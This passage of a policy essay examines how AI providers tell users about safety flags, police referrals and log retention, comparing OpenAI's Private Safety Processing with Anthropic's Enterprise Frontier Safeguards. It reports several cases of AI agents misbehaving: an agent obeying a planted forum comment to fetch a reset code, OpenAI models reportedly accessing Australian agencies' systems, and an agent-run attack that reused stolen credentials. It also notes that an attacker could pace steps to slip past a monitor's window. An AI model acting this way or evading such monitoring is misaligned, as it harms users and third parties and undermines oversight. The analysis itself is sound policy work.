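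OpenAI cited the Brazilian arrest to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. But the farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have detained him around 20 June. OpenAI's referral therefore came before the third quarter began and probably isn't one of the 200.

OpenAI now seems to refer cases to the police more often than governments ask it for users' content. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts between January and June 2026, and another 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough, because the police referrals cover a different period and one government request can cover several accounts.

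OpenAI's user data policy (OpenAI, 2026) says the company will tell users before it hands over their data in response to a government request, unless the law forbids this. OpenAI can also withhold notice in an emergency, or when someone else has taken over the account and would receive the message. If a court order forbids notice, OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. The policy makes no similar promise to people whom OpenAI reports on its own initiative, so users are more likely to hear about a government request than about a report that OpenAI chose to make.

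Anthropic's practice is harder to assess. Brinsa found no published threshold for its referrals, and the company doesn't appear to publish a count of them. Its privacy policy permits disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, which is much broader than OpenAI's stated test of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic presumably doesn't call the police about every threat to property, but users can't tell which threats it would report.

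OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the announcement also left out the number of accounts closed and chats ended. The first report would be more informative if it included how many referrals the police dropped and how many referred users were eventually told.

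### Reasons for a ban, and access to a flag

European law comes closest to requiring that people be told about their own case. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends someone's account for breaking its terms must send them a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the person broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the outcome. A message that only listed a dozen possible violations would not be enough.

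It is unclear whether Article 17 covers an AI agent. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. Our user's chat history fits this definition fairly well, since she can open and delete it. A separate safety log fits badly, because she never asked for one and didn't provide the model's replies. OpenAI publishes yearly transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but this doesn't settle whether Article 17 covers private sessions.

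Even if Article 17 applies, it requires a statement of reasons only for restrictions, not for flags. If a reviewer reads our user's session, sees the forum comment and doesn't restrict her account, the provider doesn't have to send her a statement. The Act also requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It doesn't specify how a company should word a statement of reasons for a person it has just reported.

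The GDPR gives people another way to find out, because they can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A flag or risk score attached to a user's session looks similar. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank who also worked there wanted to know who had looked at his records. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but generally not their names. By that reasoning, a European user should be able to find out when somebody opened her session and why, for example to check for account theft.

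The provider has a month to answer a request and can take up to two more if the request is complicated. It can leave out material that would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and national laws may let it withhold information that would harm a criminal investigation. But if a provider answers everyone except suspects, a fraudster can learn that he is a suspect by sending a request. To prevent this, the provider would have to include the same notice in every reply, saying that some data may be missing.

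An access request also helps only people who think to make one. The sister could ask too, but she doesn't know which company to write to, and the provider may have no reliable way to find her in the log of someone else's account.

### Tipping off and delayed notice

Money-laundering law, by contrast, forbids disclosure. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government may not tell the people involved about the report. EU law also forbids banks to tell customers about a report or an analysis of possible money laundering. Lawyers call such disclosure tipping off, and in the United Kingdom it can lead to a prison sentence.

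The rule is easy to defend for banks because a warned customer can empty his account in minutes, while investigators may need months to trace the money. But it also leaves innocent customers with closed accounts and no explanation. In the United States, a report stays secret even after the government loses interest in it, so a person may never learn why his bank suspected him.

These rules generally don't apply to AI providers, which can choose how much to tell their users. But an exception in the EU rules offers a useful comparison. Lawyers and accountants who try to talk a client out of breaking the law do not count as tipping him off. An agent that refuses to forge a doctor's letter and explains that this would be fraud is doing much the same thing. It tells the user that the request is forbidden, which he already knew, but not whether anyone has opened an investigation.

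American wiretap law shows how secrecy can be temporary. Police need a judge's order to listen to a suspect's calls, and they keep the order secret while they listen. Within 90 days after the order ends, the judge must have the people named in it told about the order, its dates and whether police intercepted anything. The judge can postpone this for good cause, and can also choose to notify other people whose conversations were overheard. The power to choose whether to notify others would suit the sister's case, because someone who has seen the case would weigh whether telling her does more good than harm.

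A provider could easily copy the timetable, but it has no judge to approve delays. The investigators who reported a user would have strong reason to keep postponing the message, especially if the report was a mistake. The provider could at least require a manager outside the investigation to give written approval for each delay, and publish how many delays lasted more than a year.

### Do explanations change behaviour?

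Explaining a decision may reduce later violations, although companies may worry that it invites arguments and teaches people to evade the rules. The best evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break their community's rules. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators, which matters for a provider that can't write each message by hand.

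The result is a correlation. Moderators choose when to explain removals, and they may do so more often for people who seem likely to listen. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. Jhaver and colleagues used statistical models to account for some of these differences, but they did not assign explanations at random.

In a separate survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, Jhaver and other colleagues found that 37 percent did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. These findings fit the forum complaints about closed ChatGPT accounts, though people who post on forums are unrepresentative.

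The lesson from Reddit applies best to users who break a rule by accident. Someone whose agent is flagged for cancelling twenty subscriptions for her elderly relatives could learn to split the work up or tell the provider in advance. The lesson applies poorly to thieves, who could use an explanation to avoid being flagged again. On Reddit, fewer removals usually mean that people have learned to follow the rules, because posts are public and moderators can see what they contain. If explanations led to fewer flags on agent sessions, the provider could not tell from the number of flags whether users were behaving better or getting better at evasion.

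### Four kinds of case

A provider's main options are to write to users as soon as software flags their session, write after an investigation, write only when it acts against an account, or publish totals without contacting anyone. How well each works depends on what caused the flag.

| Cause of the flag | Immediate notice | Delayed notice | Notice only on enforcement | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
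| False alarm | Lets the user explain, but worries many people for nothing | Lets her correct the record | She hears nothing if a reviewer clears her | Show how often the scanner is wrong |
| Stolen account | Limits the damage if it reaches the owner and not the thief | Usually too late | Arrives when the provider locks the account | No help to the owner |
| Credible threat | Warns the suspect | Protects the investigation and allows a later challenge | The ban itself is a warning | Let outsiders question the threshold |
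| Fault of the agent | Lets the user undo the damage | Leaves the damage in place for longer | She may never hear, as she broke no rule | Reveal repeated faults |

After a false alarm, the provider could add a line to the user's activity history, which would worry them less than an email about suspected fraud. For our gym user, the line might say that software flagged Tuesday's session and that a reviewer opened it and found no misuse. She could then ask the provider to delete the score. If the provider added these lines only after clearing people, they would not tip off suspects, because a suspect's history would look the same as that of someone the software never flagged. Cleared sessions that no person opened matter less, and a yearly total may be enough for those.

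When an account has been stolen, where the provider sends the notice matters more than when. A message inside the product would reach the thief, and so would an email if he controls the mailbox. The provider should lock the account first and then contact the owner in a way the thief can't intercept, such as through a phone number she registered before the suspicious activity began. It shouldn't wait for an investigation to finish, because the delay would protect only the thief. OpenAI already suspends some accounts temporarily when it suspects a takeover.

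A credible threat is the strongest case for delaying notice. If a provider decides a threat is serious enough to report, it should normally speak to the police before closing the account, because the closure may prompt the person to hide evidence or move elsewhere. But leaving the account open is also dangerous if the model is helping with a plan. The provider could have the model refuse further help while the police decide what to do.

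OpenAI has chosen to intervene earlier with some users. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. In both cases, the user learns immediately that something was flagged. These measures seem reasonable for someone who is angry but hasn't planned anything, since an interruption may calm them down. They also seem reasonable for a novelist flagged by mistake, who will at least know what happened. They would be a poor response to someone who has bought a gun and chosen a date, unless the company has contacted the police first.

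A provider that refers a user to the police should normally wait until the police have finished, then tell the user what it sent. Otherwise, someone the police cleared could have a file they know nothing about, based on only part of a conversation. Some users should never be told, though. A violent man who learns that his chats led to a police visit may blame his wife for reporting him, and her safety matters more than his claim to an explanation.

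When the agent is at fault, the usual argument for secrecy mostly doesn't apply, because the user is not a suspect. If an agent cancels the sister's membership by mistake, our user needs to know that day, before the gym gives the place to someone else. A provider that notifies users only when it punishes them would never tell her. The provider may also be reluctant to admit the fault, so a specific promise to report agent errors is more useful than a general promise to be open.

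Such a fault may harm someone other than the user. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI's models got into the agencies' systems in June. A notice to the person running the agent would not have reached the agencies. A provider that finds an intrusion like this in its logs has to contact the system's owner, who may need to reverse changes and replace passwords.

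## Can safety review work without the provider reading the logs?

Our gym user has to trust her provider's staff to open her session only for good reasons. In 2026 some large companies refused to rely on that trust. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with systems in which software still scans the logs but the provider's staff can't read them. Under these systems the customer organisation stores the logs and investigates most flags. This keeps a bank's secrets from its AI provider, but it can let the bank's security team see much of what employees do with their agents.

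### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Before June 2026, an approved business could use Anthropic's best generally available models with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic stored none of the business's prompts or outputs.

On 9 June, Anthropic ended zero retention for Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards. Businesses that wanted either model had to let their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days, whichever cloud company they bought it through. They could keep zero retention on older models.

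Anthropic argued that it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests, and a later case supports this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Those sessions would be hard to connect using a scanner that keeps nothing from earlier requests. But the case doesn't establish that the attackers had zero retention, or that 30 days is the right period.

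Only a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could open the records, but for many customers this limit was not enough. Anthropic reports that customers generally understood the security argument, but storing data with another company meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some also had to obey rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and keeping the number of reviewers small does not satisfy those rules.

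Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft sells access to Claude through its Foundry service but restricted its own staff's use of the new models. Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, which is too strong as a general claim. The GDPR allows a company to store personal data for a limited time if it has a legal basis and meets its other duties.

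Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

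On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing large financial institutions had already spent months working on it with Anthropic. OpenAI's preview therefore probably didn't inspire the design, though it may have affected the timing.

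Anthropic made exceptions to the retention requirement but did not end it, contrary to Willing's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page that lists models up to Fable 5.2 (9 November), still sets a default minimum of 30 days. The exceptions cover eligible customers' internal applications and some products built on Claude. They are temporary, and Anthropic may withdraw them.

### From request to flag

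Suppose our user works for a bank that gives its staff an agent built on an OpenAI model, with Private Safety Processing turned on. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's technical guide to the system.

Software checks each exchange between the bank's agent and the model. If an exchange looks suspicious or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

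OpenAI's software can then examine related records together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might suggest an attack.

If the software finds such a pattern, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can act against the account on that basis. The bank investigates with its own records and can send OpenAI some of them to appeal. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for its staff to review, because the law requires it to report them.

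In Anthropic's system, the customer's cloud storage holds the prompts and outputs, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent activity. It looks for stolen credentials, agents that exceed their users' intentions, and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds one of these, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security staff have to look up the session themselves.

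| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the log is | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer uses their own Claude services | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it turns this on | The customer, if it turns this on |
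| What software examines later | Stored prompts and outputs | Suspicious exchanges and a sample of others | A rolling window of activity |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged content, through approved reviewers | Alert category and severity | No prompts or outputs |
| Who reviews a flag | The provider's approved reviewers | The customer, though OpenAI decides on penalties | The customer |

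The last column describes Anthropic's system with every option turned on. Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, hold the keys, and have only software do Anthropic's part of the review, so an employee who hears that her company uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't know which of these protections it has chosen.

### What a customer-held key can do

In OpenAI's general system for business customers, one key encrypts the content, and a customer-held master key protects that key. Without the master key, nobody can read the stored content, including the customer. OpenAI warns that it can't recover the data if the customer stops using the key.

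A scanner can't find a stolen password in encrypted text, so some program has to decrypt the log first. The customer then needs to know that nobody at the provider can look at the text while the program is running. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* describes technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't easily inspect. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic evidence of which program is running there.

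Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. If a bank has checked one version of the scanner and the provider then installs another, attestation can show that the program has changed, but someone still has to work out whether the new version copies data elsewhere.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks the design is feasible and the hard part is verification. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. "Zero data retention" is therefore a misleading name for an arrangement that creates a 30-day record, even if the provider doesn't hold it.

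### How far the systems had got by December 2026

OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Convective dates the start of a phased rollout to 22 September. OpenAI's developer documentation now offers the system to approved customers and refers them to an appendix of the white paper, so the paper exists. But a company's description of its own system can't prove that its staff are unable to read the data. An independent auditor would have to examine the system in operation to establish that.

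Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Eligible customers can use it through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

OpenAI's dedicated service for running agents doesn't qualify for its zero-retention offer. The service stores working data until the customer deletes it and normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. A bank can build an agent on another OpenAI service that does qualify, but if the agent sends data to an outside tool, that tool's owner decides how long to keep it.

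Both companies' explanations have gaps. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its rolling window is, or argued that detection needs 30 days specifically. If the window were a week, a patient attacker could take one step every fortnight. Publishing the length would help that attacker, so Anthropic may have a reason to keep it secret, but customers need it to judge how much protection they are getting. OpenAI's developer documentation doesn't specify how many ordinary exchanges its sampling rule selects.

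Neither company says in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag, or if the customer is the offender. Suppose the thief with four hundred mailboxes sets up a company and gets it approved. If flags went only to him, he would learn at once that he had been detected. OpenAI would at least see the category and severity, and could close the account. Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what it learns from a flag.

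OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that software has flagged. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is sensible when the suspect is one employee and someone else receives the notice, but it would alert a customer that is itself the suspect.

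### Seeing who opened the log

A provider whose staff can read logs could tell customers each time someone reads theirs. Anthropic offers "access transparency audit logs" for this purpose to eligible organisations covered by the 30-day rule. For our user's employer, a useful entry might record that a reviewer opened Tuesday's gym session at 10:15 because software had flagged a search for a reset code.

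Such an entry notifies the organisation of a particular reading after the fact. The organisation can then ask about a reading that seems unjustified, though the entry can't prevent one. It also routinely provides the kind of information about access that the Finnish bank customer in *Pankki S* had to go to court for. The entry could also warn a suspect. If a bank's administrator is using an agent to steal customer records and also checks the access log, he will see that Anthropic has opened his session. The bank could avoid this by sending the log to someone who can't use the agent.

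An access log is less informative when only software reads the data, because there are no human visits to report. A customer that stores the data itself can record each time the provider's scanner fetches something, without relying on the provider's access log. But that record won't show what the scanner did with the text.

The cloud company may also read the logs. Under the 30-day rule, businesses using Claude through Amazon Bedrock had to turn on data retention there, and the records stayed with Amazon. Anthropic refers these businesses to Amazon's documentation for the details, so its promise about its small group of reviewers may not cover Amazon's staff. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock, but neither company's staff can review the conversations.

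### Who was able to bargain

Anthropic announced an alternative twelve weeks after its new rule. In the meantime, the affected businesses could refuse the new models, go to a competitor or negotiate. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

Notice made this possible, because businesses with zero retention had to change a setting before they could use the new models and could hardly miss the rule. But notice worked because these businesses also had money, lawyers and another provider to turn to. Help Net Security describes those consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small firm would have had much less influence, and OpenAI still limits customer-held keys to business and education customers with a named account representative.

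Individual users had no comparable choice. Anthropic said the June rule didn't affect its consumer plans because it already stored their sessions. OpenAI's system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans, even the paid ones. Our user can object to the terms she accepted, but no provider will redesign its product to keep her subscription.

Part of this difference is justified. A bank has security staff who can investigate an employee, whereas an individual customer is usually the person under suspicion. If the provider sent flags only to that customer, a fraudster would be reviewing his own case. Someone else has to review flags on personal accounts, but this doesn't explain why individuals can't see a list of the times staff opened their sessions. The provider could add each entry after clearing it, so that suspects learn nothing from the list during an investigation.

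### When colleagues do the reviewing

The companies that objected to Anthropic's reviewers mostly wanted their own staff to review flags instead. Help Net Security points out that these companies now have to find people to do it. Safety review also becomes workplace monitoring when employers review their own employees' flags.

Suppose our user asks the bank's agent to cancel her gym membership, and it obeys the planted forum comment and searches for a reset code. The Safety Case contains none of her words, but it leads the bank's security team to a log stored in the bank's own account. A colleague of hers who opens the log might read a message about her sister's operation. Many people would rather have a stranger at an AI company read such a message than have a colleague read it.

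The colleague also has advantages over the outside reviewer. He can phone her, find out within minutes whether she asked for the reset code, and help her change her password. He may also know that her team legitimately tests stolen passwords, which an outside reviewer could easily mistake for an attack.

The provider's promises don't limit what the employer does. Anthropic may be unable to read the bank's logs or train on them, but a manager could still ask the security team for an employee's sessions during a dispute about overtime. The risk depends on what the employer can decrypt. Wells Fargo, which helped shape Anthropic's system, says its logs stay in its own environment under its own keys. Convective's account of OpenAI's system doesn't make clear whether the customer's key alone can open a record.

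An employer therefore has to decide what to tell its staff, subject to local notice rules. "Our AI provider can't read your data" would be true but could mislead staff into thinking that nobody can. A fair notice would also say that the provider's software scans sessions, that named roles in the security team can open them, and whether managers or the personnel department can ever see the results. The provider knows best what the scanner examines, so it could write that part of the notice. The employer could also require managers to get approval from outside their own department before opening a log.

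### Does software need the same notice as a person?

Some people may feel that a scan by software hardly counts as reading, because it doesn't expose private details to a person who might recognise someone in the logs or gossip about them. Help Net Security observes that the business customers objected to who would review their data, but not to review itself, which gives this view some support.

But those financial institutions accepted scanning after asking who would hold the data and the keys, what software could read, and when a person could look. Their example shows that well-informed customers may accept automated scanning, but it gives no reason to think that people would accept it without being told.

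A scan can also affect someone if no person reads the session. OpenAI can penalise an account based on a category and a severity level. In the gym case, those might be "credential theft" and "high". The full log would clear our user, but OpenAI's staff can't see it, so the bank has to spot the mistake and appeal. If the bank doesn't tell our user about the flag, she can't help. Taking people out of the provider's review therefore makes notice of a case more important.

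Automated scanning leaves the provider with less to explain. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* lists three things that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should be told: where the company stores it, how long it keeps it, and what it will do with it, such as training on it or showing it to people. If no employee or contractor can open a session, the provider doesn't have to explain why one might. But users still need to know where the log is stored, how long the provider keeps it, and what a flag can lead to.

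How much notice a scan needs depends more on its consequences than on whether a person or a program carries it out. Software that removes hidden instructions from a web page and doesn't keep the page needs little more than a line in the privacy policy. If a scan can get a user's account closed or lead a colleague to read her email, the provider should show her a notice before she connects her mailbox.
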